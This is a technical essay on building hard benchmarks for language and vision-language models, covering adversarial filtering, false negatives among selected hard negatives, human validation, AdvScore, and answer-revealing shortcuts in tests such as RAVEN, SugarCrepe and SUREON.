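
The HellaSwag score comes from Chizhov and colleagues, who also ran Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, without the beginnings of the items. It still got 70% right, close to what BERT had scored on SWAG from the endings alone. HellaSwag was built to fix that weakness in SWAG. Adversarial filtering protects a test only against models about as capable as the adversary. HellaSwag's filter removed the cues that BERT-Large could detect in 2019, but GPT's endings contain many other mistakes that a better model recognises easily.

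The strongest models also have little left to gain on HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the items, and it labelled 8.0% as having more than one correct ending. That is as large as the share Qwen got wrong, though they may not be the same items.

WinoGrande has lasted somewhat better. *WinoWhat* (2025), which paraphrases WinoGrande's sentences, lists scores of 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. These are older models, so the figures don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

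Both benchmarks are still used for smaller models and for comparing training methods, as in *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) and *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026). The first paper describes HellaSwag as a significant challenge for language models. That is fair for very small models, since Llama 3.2 1B scores 62%, but badly out of date for large ones.

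### How filtering differs from similarity selection

The methods differ in what they need and what they throw away.

| Method | What it optimises | Labels needed | What it removes | Dependence on one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity selection | Closeness of the negatives to the positive | Which examples are positives | Negatives far from the positive | The selecting encoder defines closeness |
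| SWAG and HellaSwag | The classifier's errors on items it did not train on | Which ending is real | Wrong endings the classifier rejects | The adversary decides what is easy, and the generator limits what can replace it |
| AFLite | The errors of linear classifiers on items they did not train on | The right answer to every item | Whole items with predictable answers | One encoder supplies all the embeddings |
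| ImageNet-A | The errors of a fixed classifier | The class of every image | Images the classifier recognises | ResNet-50 decides which images can enter |

AFLite resembles similarity selection because it also works in the embedding space of one pretrained encoder. If that encoder doesn't separate running dogs from sleeping ones, AFLite's classifiers can't predict the answers to items that depend on the difference, so AFLite keeps those items. The test then becomes concentrated on distinctions the encoder misses, as it does under similarity selection.

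The two methods disagree when the encoder represents the difference only faintly. In the earlier example, similarity selection chose the sleeping dogs at (3, 4) as the hard negative for the running dogs at (4, 3). But if the first coordinate is always larger than the second for running dogs and smaller for sleeping dogs, a linear classifier can get every picture right by subtracting one coordinate from the other. AFLite would then delete these items as too predictable.

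This gives AFLite some protection against mistaking a small difference for no difference. It also means AFLite can delete good items. In WinoGrande, RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the task before it produced the embeddings. If it had properly inferred that the piano was too wide, the embedding might contain that answer, and a linear classifier could recover it. The item would then get a high predictability score even though it contained no shortcut.

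### Whether filtering removes shortcuts or skills

Bowman and Dahl's main objection is that adversarial filtering removes the items the adversary gets right, which may include items testing skills the benchmark is supposed to cover. They also warn that it rewards models for being "different without being better", since a new model can lead just by making different mistakes from the adversary.

An invented example shows both problems. A test has 100 items on negation and 100 on counting. The adversary gets 95 of the negation items and 40 of the counting items right, or 67.5% overall. The designer keeps only the items it got wrong, 5 on negation and 60 on counting, so negation shrinks from half of the test to 8%. Suppose a new model gets 50% right on each skill, which makes it worse than the adversary overall. If its mistakes are unrelated to the adversary's, it will still score about 50% on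 the filtered test, where the adversary scores zero.

In the ANLI results, the ranking of two models clearly depends on the adversary. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same two ordinary datasets, and RoBERTa did better on both. On the first round of ANLI, where writers had tried to fool BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT 0%. On the third round, where they had tried to fool versions of RoBERTa, BERT scored 28.8% and RoBERTa 22.1%. Both third-round scores are below chance, so neither model can do the task there. Phang and colleagues found that automatically filtered tests similarly penalize models related to the adversary.

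The best defence of filtering came a year before Bowman and Dahl's paper. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out what AFLite is trying to approximate. Out of all subsets $S$ with at least $n$ items, the ideal filter would find the one with the lowest average predictability:

$$\min_{|S|\ge n}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(S)$$

This average is a classifier's expected accuracy on items it was not trained on. An item's score depends on which others are in the subset, as the waiter's did, so finding the exact answer would mean trying an infeasible number of subsets. AFLite approximates it by deleting the most predictable items a few at a time.

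Le Bras and colleagues argue that AFLite mostly removes spurious patterns, which predict the answer in one dataset but have nothing to do with the task. They tested this on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which a system judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. They trained RoBERTa separately on the third of the data that AFLite chose, on a random third, and on all of it, then tested each version on HANS, a set of pairs designed to catch systems that rely on shared words and phrases.

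| Type of misleading overlap in HANS | All of SNLI | Random third | Third chosen by AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| The same run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| A complete phrase from the first sentence | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The model trained on AFLite's selection did best, even though that selection was only a third of the data. This is good evidence that the deleted items had encouraged a shortcut. On other tests the benefit was smaller or absent, and on some the random third did slightly better. In a similar experiment with photographs, AFLite's selection beat a random one of the same size on ImageNet-A by 10.4% to 8.5%, but training on all of ImageNet gave 20.6%.

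These experiments answer only part of the objection. They show that filtered data can be better for training, but Bowman and Dahl are concerned with what a filtered test covers. A more direct check is to compare how far filtering lowers the scores of models and people. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more heavily with three different encoders.

| Version of SNLI | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|
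| Random subset | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Filtered with ESIM and GloVe embeddings | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Filtered with BERT embeddings | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa embeddings | 62.6% | 77.8% |

With the strongest filter, RoBERTa lost 25.7 points and people lost 10.3. The human scores come from the labels that five annotators had given each pair, so the fall means that people disagree more about the items that remain. Some of RoBERTa's fall probably has the same cause. (Mislabelled items don't always survive, however. In an artificial dataset in which Le Bras and colleagues had flipped some labels, AFLite removed most of the flipped examples.)

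Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove items that are "genuinely easy" and contain no shortcut, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Filtering does remove shortcuts, but a high predictability score can't show whether an item was easy because of a shortcut or for a legitimate reason.

A designer can limit the damage by labelling each item with the skill it requires before filtering, then checking afterwards that every skill is still well represented. Keeping the deleted items also helps, because models can then be scored on the full test as well as the filtered one. Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande's deleted items as extra training data, which makes them much less useful for scoring models.

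## Checking that the negatives are wrong and that people can tell

Selecting negatives by similarity can make false negatives common in a test even when they are rare in the pool, because any item that fits a caption is also similar to it.

Suppose that a pool holds 5,000 images, and that ten others fit a caption as well as the labelled one does. If a designer draws 24 negatives at random, the average number of false negatives among them is

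$$24\times\frac{10}{4{,}999}=0.048$$

About 95% of the random draws contain no false negative. A judge who recognises every fitting image, and guesses when there are several, would score about 98% across all the draws.

If the designer takes the 24 nearest images instead, a good encoder may put eight of the ten false negatives among them. False negatives would then make up 33% of the chosen negatives, compared with 0.2% of the pool. The judge would see nine fitting images and have to guess which one has the label, so the judge would be right one time in nine. With $m$ false negatives the judge's chance is $1/(m+1)$, so even one false negative reduces it to half.

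Improving the encoder makes this worse. If the encoder placed all ten among the nearest 24, the judge would be right one time in eleven. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trend in training data, where a better retriever ranks more unlabelled positives at the top. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) measured the trend on questions labelled as having no answer in the retrieved passages. The label was wrong at least 1.6% of the time with a basic keyword search and at least 16.4% with a stronger retriever.

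### How common false negatives are

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, checked the labels of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs in which each caption is labelled as fitting only one image. Five models each proposed their five best matches for 1,333 captions and 1,261 images. Crowd workers then judged 43,200 pairs, a tenth of them controls with known answers, and accepted 21,995. After the researchers added matches from an earlier relabelling, the average caption had 8.5 fitting images, so the ten fitting images in the example above are realistic.

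Workers accepted 84% of CLIP's first choices, but only about 40% are right according to the original labels. Roughly 44 of every 60 apparent errors were therefore acceptable matches. However, 33.5 of the 84 percentage points were pairs that workers called only partly right. In the sample question, the caption "A gray horse grazing in a field on a sunny day" is partly right for a photograph of a grey horse and a white one. That photograph would be an excellent hard negative in a test of counting. If only full matches count, at least 10 of the 60 apparent errors were still correct. A designer therefore has to decide whether partial matches are acceptable before anyone can count the false negatives.

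In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave each COCO image the caption of a similar image, chosen with a text encoder. Two annotators judged 400 of these swaps, mixed with 100 control pairs, without knowing which were which. When the results are weighted to represent the whole set, 61% of the swapped captions were called wrong by both annotators and 66% by at least one. Neither annotator called the remaining third or so wrong. Each caption could go to only one image, so many images did not get their nearest caption. An unrestricted search would probably produce more false negatives.

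Text collections vary widely in how many of their supposed negatives are actually relevant. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, relabelled parts of two retrieval benchmarks and found that the original labels had missed 29,824 relevant passages and included 6,976. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o to check the hard negatives in retrieval training sets. In MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions, it found at least one false negative for 67% of the questions, according to the paper's table (the text gives 56%). In a set of scientific papers, the figure was 3%.

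At the low end, an audit in *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level image and text retrieval, found that three of 120 highly ranked documents (2.5%) were false negatives, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 7%. Rates differ so much between benchmarks that a designer can't rely on a figure from another one.

### What the very hardest negatives contain

Training experiments give more direct evidence that false negatives gather at the top of the ranking. In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained an image encoder to match two altered copies of a photograph and tell them apart from thousands of other photographs, the negatives. Training on only the hardest 5% of negatives brought the encoder within 0.7 points of the accuracy it reached with all of them. But the hardest 0.1% did harm, and the researchers used ImageNet's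 class labels to find out why.

| Negatives removed from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8% |
| The hardest 0.1% | 66.3% |
| Only those in the hardest 0.1% that share the query's class | 66.4% |
| Only those in the hardest 0.1% from other classes | 63.7% |

All the harm came from images of the same class, which are false negatives if the aim is to recognise classes. Equally hard true negatives helped. These results come from a setting that gives the hardest negatives extra weight, and at the default setting the differences were only a few tenths of a point.

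### Remedies and their costs

**Having people check the negatives.** In a test with fixed options, people need to check only the negatives used. In their second round, Chun and colleagues paid $0.78, including fees, for 18 new pairs and two controls, or about 4.3 cents per new pair. At that rate, checking 24 negatives for each of 1,000 captions would cost about $1,040 with one vote per pair and $3,120 with three.

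A test that requires searching a whole collection is harder to check, because every unlabelled item counts as a negative. Designers usually have judges examine the top results from several retrievers, and they assume the rest are irrelevant. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), which presents two medical benchmarks on maternal and newborn health, found in a second round of judging that its first pool had caught only about half of the known relevant passages. It then pooled the top 20 results from six retrievers of different kinds.

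Judges should also see the candidates that compete with the marked answer. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) describes a check in which annotators view the marked image beside other candidates and reject a query that fits many of them. For *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026), reviewers checked folders that mixed known positives with three times as many hard negatives, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one.

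**Skipping the nearest candidates** takes almost no effort, but it is unreliable. Workers accepted 84% of CLIP's top-ranked candidates in COCO and 68% of its fifth-ranked ones, so skipping four would hardly help. In the pool example, suppose skipping the nearest ten removes six of the eight false negatives. At least two remain, so the flawless judge is still right at most one time in three. Skipping also discards the true negatives that Cai and colleagues found useful.

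**Accepting several answers.** The designer can keep the false negatives and count them as right. For rankings, Chun and colleagues recommend mAP@R. If $R$ images fit a caption, its score is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}P(i)\,\text{rel}(i)$$

where $\text{rel}(i)$ is 1 if the image at rank $i$ fits and 0 if it does not, and $P(i)$ is the share of fitting images among the first $i$. The benchmark's score is the average over all captions. Suppose eight images fit. A system that gets only its first choice wrong scores 66%, and a system that gets only its first choice right scores 12.5%. Under the usual rule, which looks at the first choice alone, they would score 0% and 100%. People shown such rankings clearly preferred the one with a single mistake at the top.

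New labels can reverse a comparison even under the usual rule. On COCO's original labels, the largest CLIP model put a right answer first 46% of the time, compared with 38% for an older model, PCME. On the new labels, CLIP scored 72% and PCME 75%, though a version of PCME had helped propose the new matches, which may have favoured it. But accepting several answers makes guessing easier. If nine of 25 images count as right, a random guesser scores 36% instead of 4%, so a designer may do better to drop such an item.

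Checking negatives with a second model is cheap at scale, but the model's judgements need checking too. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On 670 pairs of questions and negatives, Thakur and colleagues found a kappa of 0.39 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.32 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.31 to 0.37 with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model.

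The smallest Qwen3 model relabelled 31% of the negatives as positives, and the largest relabelled 16%. Compared with no relabelling, retrievers trained on the largest model's labels were slightly better and those trained on the smallest model's labels were worse, so the smallest model's extra relabelling was probably mostly mistaken.

Such mistakes are especially damaging in a test. A checker that can't tell running dogs from sleeping ones will classify sleeping dogs as fitting "animals are running". If the designer trusts it, the test loses a sound hard negative, and most such losses occur where models are weak. The checker should therefore only flag negatives, and people should decide which to remove.

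Ban and colleagues had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argue opposite sides of whether the passage in each pair was relevant, for up to two rounds, and sent the pair to people only if the copies still disagreed. They tested this on 700 expert-labelled pairs, averaging the accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages so that both counted equally. A single copy scored 73.9%, and three crowd workers voting together scored 93.8%. The debating copies scored 95.2% on the 96.5% of cases where they agreed. This result is promising, but it comes from passages with known answers, which are easier to check than photographs.

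Weng and colleagues set targets for their model judge in advance. At least 90% of the captions it called wrong had to be wrong, and it could reject no more than 5% of the original captions. It missed both targets, at 87% and 11%, so they based their claim on the human votes instead. Other designers could do the same, though people make mistakes too. Both annotators rejected 3 of the 50 original captions among the controls.

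### Running the human check

Judging negatives one at a time finds false negatives, but it doesn't show that people can solve the finished items. To check this, the designer has to have people answer the items with exactly the information a system gets. These people should have the skill at the level the designer claims to test, so clinicians are needed for a medical benchmark but not for a test of everyday photographs. A few control items with obvious answers will catch people who aren't paying attention.

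The reported human score should come from different people than those whose votes were used to remove faulty items. Suppose three people guess on a set of unanswerable yes-or-no items and average 50%. If the designer deletes the items that all three got wrong, an eighth of the total, the same answers now average 57%, even though the remaining items are still unanswerable.

Agreement between people helps explain a low human score. Suppose people score 80% on each of two tests. In the first, a fifth of the marked answers are wrong, and everyone agrees on a different option for those items. In the second, the items are sound, but each person gets a random fifth of them wrong. Three people will all be right on 80% of the first test but only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the second. A false negative instead makes people split between two particular options. A designer can tell these cases apart by recording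 every answer, not just the majority vote.

*NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of whether image generators follow prompts that contain negation, shows how to report agreement. Three people judged each of 600 images. They were unanimous on 88.3% of the affirmative statements about the images but only 70.2% of the negated ones, so negation was harder for people too. The benchmark scores each person against the other two, because a majority vote of all three would include the vote being scored. This slightly understates how well people do, since two votes are a less reliable standard than three.

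The number of items determines how precise the human score is. With one answer per item, a human score of 90% has these 95% intervals:

| Items answered | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84.1–95.9% |
| 200 | 85.8–94.2% |
| 500 | 87.4–92.6% |
| 1,000 | 88.1–91.9% |

Collecting more answers to the same items helps less than adding items, because people tend to fail on the same ones. If $k$ people answer each of $n$ items and their results on an item have a correlation of $\rho$, the answers are worth

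$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 items, three people and a correlation of 0.5, 300 answers are worth 150. Similarly, if a check of 100 items finds no faulty ones, the true share could still be as high as 3%.

### How AdvScore combines human and model results

A low model score is more informative if people do well on the same items. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turn this comparison into a number called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. People and models go on the same scale. A test taker with skill $s$ answers question $j$, of difficulty $d_j$, correctly with probability

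$$P_j(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j(s-d_j)}}$$

The discrimination $\gamma_j$ measures how much skill matters. If it is near zero, everyone has about an even chance, as happens when a question is ambiguous. AdvScore then combines three quantities:

- **The margin**, $\mu_j$, is the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the same probability for skilled models. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group, and each group is represented by its mean skill.
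- **The disagreement**, $\delta_j$, is how much the probability of a correct answer varies among expert people, who are at least one standard deviation above the human average.
- **The informativeness**, $\kappa_j$, measures how well the question separates stronger from weaker test takers. For positive $\gamma_j$, the paper's definition simplifies to $1-e^{-\gamma_j}$. (It is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.)

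The score of a question is

$$\text{AdvScore}_j=\frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

and the score of a benchmark is the average over its questions. Here are two invented questions with a difficulty of 0.5, for skilled people at 1 and skilled models at 0.

| | Clear question ($\gamma=2$) | Ambiguous question ($\gamma=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people's chance | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Skilled models' chance | 0.27 | 0.49 |
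| Margin $\mu$ | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Disagreement $\delta$ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Informativeness $\kappa$ | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| AdvScore | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The ambiguous question gets almost no credit, as it should, because its discrimination is low. The disagreement term, which Sung and colleagues added to penalise ambiguity, contributes nothing because it uses the experts' fitted probabilities instead of their actual answers, and on an ambiguous question those probabilities are all close to one half.

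Sung and colleagues applied the score to four sets of questions, using ten models released from 2020 to 2024. AdvQA is their own set of 182 trivia questions, whose writers could see several models' responses while writing. TrickMe is an earlier trivia set of the same kind, FM2 consists of claims to judge as true or false, and Bamboogle's questions require two steps of reasoning.

| Questions | Margin | AdvScore in 2024 | Change since 2020 |
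|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 | Smallest fall |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 | Highest in 2020, then a sharp fall |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 | Below zero since 2022 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 | Below zero since 2022 |

A negative score means skilled models did better than skilled people, so by 2022 two of the four sets no longer showed a human advantage. Only one of the ten models dates from 2020, so the starting points are uncertain, and all ten are too old to show whether AdvQA is still hard.

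AdvQA's human answers came partly from eight teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came only from crowd workers. Some of the gap between 0.31 and −0.21 may therefore be due to who answered rather than to the questions.

Putting everyone on one scale of skill also causes a problem. If the skilled models in a set have a higher average skill than the skilled people, the formula gives every question with positive discrimination a negative margin, regardless of how often people and models answered it correctly. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People got it right 45% of the time and models 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates can mislead. But designers of hard negatives want questions that people answer correctly far more often than models do, so both success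 rates belong beside each item's AdvScore.

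## Checking that the selection has not created a new shortcut

A test can pass every human check even when the options alone reveal the right answer, because people solve the items in the intended way and seldom notice the pattern. Choosing wrong options for their closeness to the answer or the image can create such a pattern, so a designer should rerun the blind baselines on the new options.

### When the answer sits among its own variants

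RAVEN, released in 2019, is a computer-generated version of a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last panel missing, and the system must choose it from eight options. The designers made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its size or colour. The wrong options therefore tend to resemble the answer more than they resemble each other.

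To illustrate the problem, suppose a question has four options and the answer is a large black triangle. The table compares two ways of making the wrong options and shows how many features each option shares with the other three.

| Single changes to the answer | Shared features | Options from a tree | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black triangle (answer) | 6 | Large black triangle (answer) | 5 |
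| Small black triangle | 4 | Small black triangle | 5 |
| Large white triangle | 4 | Large white triangle | 5 |
| Large black square | 4 | Small white triangle | 5 |

If each wrong option is made by changing one attribute of the correct answer, a system can find the answer by picking the option that has most in common with the rest. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained models on RAVEN's options with the puzzle hidden. A ResNet classifier scored about 72% and CoPINet, a model designed for these puzzles, scored about 94%, where chance is 12.5%. CoPINet had scored about 91% with the whole puzzle in view, so that earlier score was not evidence that it could reason about the grid.

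The repaired version, I-RAVEN, builds the options as a tree. It starts with the answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed, such as small instead of large. It then copies both options and makes the same change to a second attribute in each copy, which gives the four options on the right of the table. A third round gives eight. Each changed attribute then has two values, each shared by half the options, so no option is more typical than another. CoPINet's score fell to about 14% when it was given only the options, and was about 46% when it was also given the puzzle.

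Choosing wrong options with an encoder can make the answer the most central option, the one closest on average to the others, as RAVEN's single changes do. Suppose each wrong option's embedding is a step of length $r$ from the answer's, and the steps are at right angles to each other. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Each wrong option is then at a squared distance of $r^2$ from the answer and $2r^2$ from every other wrong option. With four options, the average squared distance to the rest is $r^2$ for the answer and $5r^2/3$ for each wrong option.

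To check for this, a designer can find the option in each item with the highest average similarity to the others. In a sound four-option test, that option should be the answer about 25% of the time. If it is the answer much more often, the designer can copy I-RAVEN's tree in the embedding space. For an answer $a$ and two hard negatives $b$ and $c$, the third negative should be the candidate nearest to $b+c-a$. If a candidate lies exactly there, the four options form a parallelogram. If $b-a$ and $c-a$ are also equally long and at right angles, the parallelogram is a square, and no option is more central than the others. The pool may have no candidate close to $b+c-a$, so the designer should repeat the check after choosing the third negative.

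### When the wrong options read differently

Composition tests check whether a model is sensitive to how the parts of a caption fit together. For a given photograph, the model has to pick "a girl in white facing a man in black" over the same caption with the colours swapped. Before 2023, designers mostly generated the incorrect captions with simple rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words. These rules produced nonsensical captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", as well as ungrammatical ones.

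*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two text-only models with 17 CLIP models on ten tasks from three of these tests. One text-only model, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates its grammar. Each picked the caption it rated higher, without using the image. On nine of the ten tasks, at least one text-only model beat every CLIP model. On one task with swapped words, Vera scored 70.8% and the best CLIP model scored 32.7%.

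SugarCrepe then introduced a replacement benchmark of the same name, built from COCO's photographs and captions. ChatGPT altered each caption by replacing, swapping or adding something, with instructions to keep it fluent and sensible. The benchmark leaves out negated captions, because "no" or "not" would reveal which caption was wrong. People removed altered captions that still fitted the photograph, and a filter balanced the rest.

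For each item, the filter subtracts each text-only model's score for the wrong caption from its score for the right one. The two resulting gaps, each between −1 and 1, place the item in a cell of a 100 × 100 grid. Every cell has a mirror cell in which both gaps have the opposite sign, and the filter keeps the same number of items from each. Suppose one cell holds 30 items whose right caption is slightly more plausible and slightly more grammatical, and its mirror cell holds 12. The filter keeps those 12 and a random 12 of the 30, so each text-only model scores the right caption higher in half of the 24 items kept.

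Balancing both gaps together, rather than one at a time, keeps a system from gaining anything by combining plausibility with grammar. Apart from small differences within cells, any weighted sum of the two gaps also picks the right answer only half the time.

On the final 7,512 items, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50% on every kind of alteration, and people scored 97% to 100%. Removing the shortcut also reduced the measured benefit of a training method. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model with word-replaced captions as negatives and another without them. The first model scored 17 points higher than the second (94.5% to 77.1%) on wrong captions made by the old rules, but only 3.5 points higher on SugarCrepe's replaced words.

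### Why one filter was not enough

SugarCrepe still has shortcuts that its two filtering models could not detect. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model, which predicts a caption word by word, and fine-tuned it on COCO's captions. They then tested it without the images, selecting the caption whose words it rated as more predictable on average. It scored 82.4%, while a small CLIP model that used the images scored 72.9%.

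The captioning model scored 98% to 99% when ChatGPT had added something to the caption. Length is one likely reason. LLaMA-13B, a language model with no special training for the task, scored 92% to 94% on these items by picking the caption with the higher total probability. Each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so the longer caption usually has the lower total.

Fine-tuning on COCO raised the captioning model's score from 79.0% to 82.4%, which suggests that COCO's style also helps identify the right caption. Two models closely related to the filter's grammar model but trained for other tasks scored about 68%. As with HellaSwag, filtering protected the test mainly against the models used in the filter.

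Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source. They also recommend matching two captions to two images at once, as in Winoground, a small handwritten composition test. To pass an item, a model must score each caption higher with its own image than with the other, and each image higher with its own caption than with the other. A model that ignores the images gives each caption the same score with both images, so it ranks the same caption first for both and fails the item.

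This scoring is also stricter for models that don't use a shortcut. A model that scores pairs at random passes only if both correct pairs outscore both incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 16.7% of the time. *CompoSET* (2026), a paper on a newer composition test, reports that a small CLIP model scores 78.6% on SugarCrepe and 7.5% on Winoground. Shortcuts probably explain only part of that difference, because Winoground also requires common sense and attention to small visual details.

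### Matching the style of real answers

Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent differences in style while writing the options for *SUREON*, a benchmark of questions about surgical videos. For each question, three language models each write six wrong options after reading up to 100 right answers to other questions as examples of style. The test then draws its wrong options at random from these 18, including options from at least two of the models.

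The researchers compared this method with simpler ones by giving Qwen3-VL-8B the question and options without the video. They tested the model as released and after training on questions and options of the same kind. With six wrong options, random guessing would be correct 14.3% of the time.

| Wrong options | Without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to other questions | 46.3% | 62.3% |
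| Qwen3.5 alone | 33.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 alone, with style examples | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| Three generators, with style examples | 27.7% | 72.5% |

Generated options were harder for the untrained model, probably because they suited the question better. But the trained model did best on generated options, so the generators had left patterns it could learn. Reused answers contained fewer such patterns, which supports the advice to take right and wrong options from the same source. The style examples helped a little, and using three generators instead of Qwen3.5 alone improved the scores by only 0.7 to 2.5 points.

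Perez and colleagues therefore added two filters. The first discarded questions that text-only models repeatedly got right, which removed 62% of the eligible training questions. The second redrew the wrong options for each remaining test question, up to 32 times, until a specially trained Qwen3 model answered incorrectly without the video.

The second filter lowered the text-only score of a Qwen3 model trained on the data from 36.5% to 21.4%. The score of Gemma 4, which was not used in the filtering, fell only from 23.2% to 22.9%. Perez and colleagues take Gemma's low score as evidence that the questions are not hard for Qwen alone. However, Gemma was not trained on this kind of question, so it had no chance to learn the patterns the filter targets. A Gemma model trained on the same data would be a better test.

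On the 340 questions that surgeons then approved, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.8% without the video and 52.2% with it. Chance is 14.6%, and surgeons scored 64.9%. Without the video, Gemini may have answered some questions correctly by knowing how operations usually go.

### When the most similar option is always wrong

GroundAttack, the repair that Zhang and colleagues applied to NExT-QA and MMStar, could create the opposite of the shortcut it removes. It selects wrong options for their similarity to the image, but the right answer isn't selected this way. If the right answer is usually the option least similar to the image, a system can find it by picking the least similar option.

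A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the right answer is no closer to the image than a typical one of the 128 generated options, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 129. If the designer keeps the four most similar wrong options, the answer is the least similar of the five unless it ranks in the top four. That happens with probability

$$\frac{125}{129}=0.97$$

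A system that picks the least similar option would then score 97%. Taking the closest option from each of four clusters, as GroundAttack does, changes this little. With 32 options per cluster, the probability is

$$\int_0^1\left(1-u^{32}\right)^4du\approx0.94$$

where $u$ is the share of generated options that are less similar to the image than the answer is. These figures are probably too high for the real test, because right answers tend to match the image better than a typical generated option does. Zhang and colleagues give no score for SigLIP, the selecting encoder, on the new options, so the true figure is unknown.

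One result might look like a sign of the reversed shortcut. Without the question, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored 18.41% on the new NExT-QA options, where chance is 20%. If Zhang and colleagues used the 4,996 validation questions, as their percentages suggest, the standard error of a guesser's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{4{,}996}}=0.0057$$

or 0.57 percentage points. The gap of 1.59 points is 2.8 standard errors, and a guesser would land that far from 20% in only about one run in 200. The gap therefore exceeds ordinary sampling error. But this is one of ten blind scores on the new options (five models on two benchmarks), and the chance that at least one of ten guessers would be that far out is about 5%.

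The gap also has ordinary explanations. If the model gave no readable answer on 8% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 18.4%, and a preference for one answer position could have a similar effect. The other nine blind scores were all above 20%, so some models may still be using a little of the original shortcut, but the results give no good evidence that any model is using the reversed one.

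The reversed shortcut may still be present. Nothing would lead a model that has never seen the test to pick the option that fits the image worst, but a model trained on similar items could learn to. On a two-option test, a score far below 50% is as much of a warning as one far above it. In SugarCrepe, for example, LLaMA-13B scored 16.3% on captions with an added object when it chose the caption with the higher average probability per word instead of the higher total. Choosing the other caption each time would score 83.7%.

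With more options, the designer should record where the right answer ranks when an encoder sorts the options by similarity to the image. In a five-option test, it should take each rank about 20% of the time. A designer who checks only how often it comes first would miss an answer that always comes last.

If the ranks are uneven, the designer can draw a number from 0 to 4 for each item, choose that many wrong options that are closer to the image than the answer is, and choose the rest from options slightly farther away than the answer. For some items, the pool will not contain enough closer or farther options, and dropping many of these items could make the ranks uneven again. This method also balances only one encoder's ranking, so the designer should repeat the count with an encoder that was not used in the selection.

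### When a model learns to reject every change

If every altered caption in a test is wrong, a model can raise its score by detecting alterations, even when the wrong options contain no obvious flaw. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues showed this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) by adding hard positives, altered captions that still fit the image. For a photograph captioned "brown grass", the hard negative is "blue grass" and the hard positive is "chestnut grass".

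Their test has 56,191 such sets of three captions. In about half, the researchers replaced a word or phrase, using hand-written substitutes for 24 attributes and 14 relations. In the rest, they changed the order of phrases. For example, "the black cat and the carpeted floor" becomes "the carpeted floor and the black cat", which means the same thing. The hard negative describes a carpeted cat and a black floor.

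The usual score is how often a model rates the original caption above the hard negative. The stricter score requires the model to rate both correct captions above the hard negative, which lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 33.3%. The table gives the usual score, then the stricter one.

| Model | Replaced words | Reordered phrases |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 / 46.8 | 60.5 / 49.6 |
| NegCLIP (trained on hard negatives) | 68.6 / 52.1 | 70.9 / 56.7 |
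| DAC-LLM (trained on hard negatives and extra captions) | 87.6 / 48.9 | 72.0 / 61.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues' model, hard negatives only | 73.9 / 55.7 | 74.3 / 60.5 |
| Kamath and colleagues' model, hard negatives and positives | 69.0 / 58.0 | 73.2 / 61.1 |
| People | 97 / 97 | 100 / 100 |

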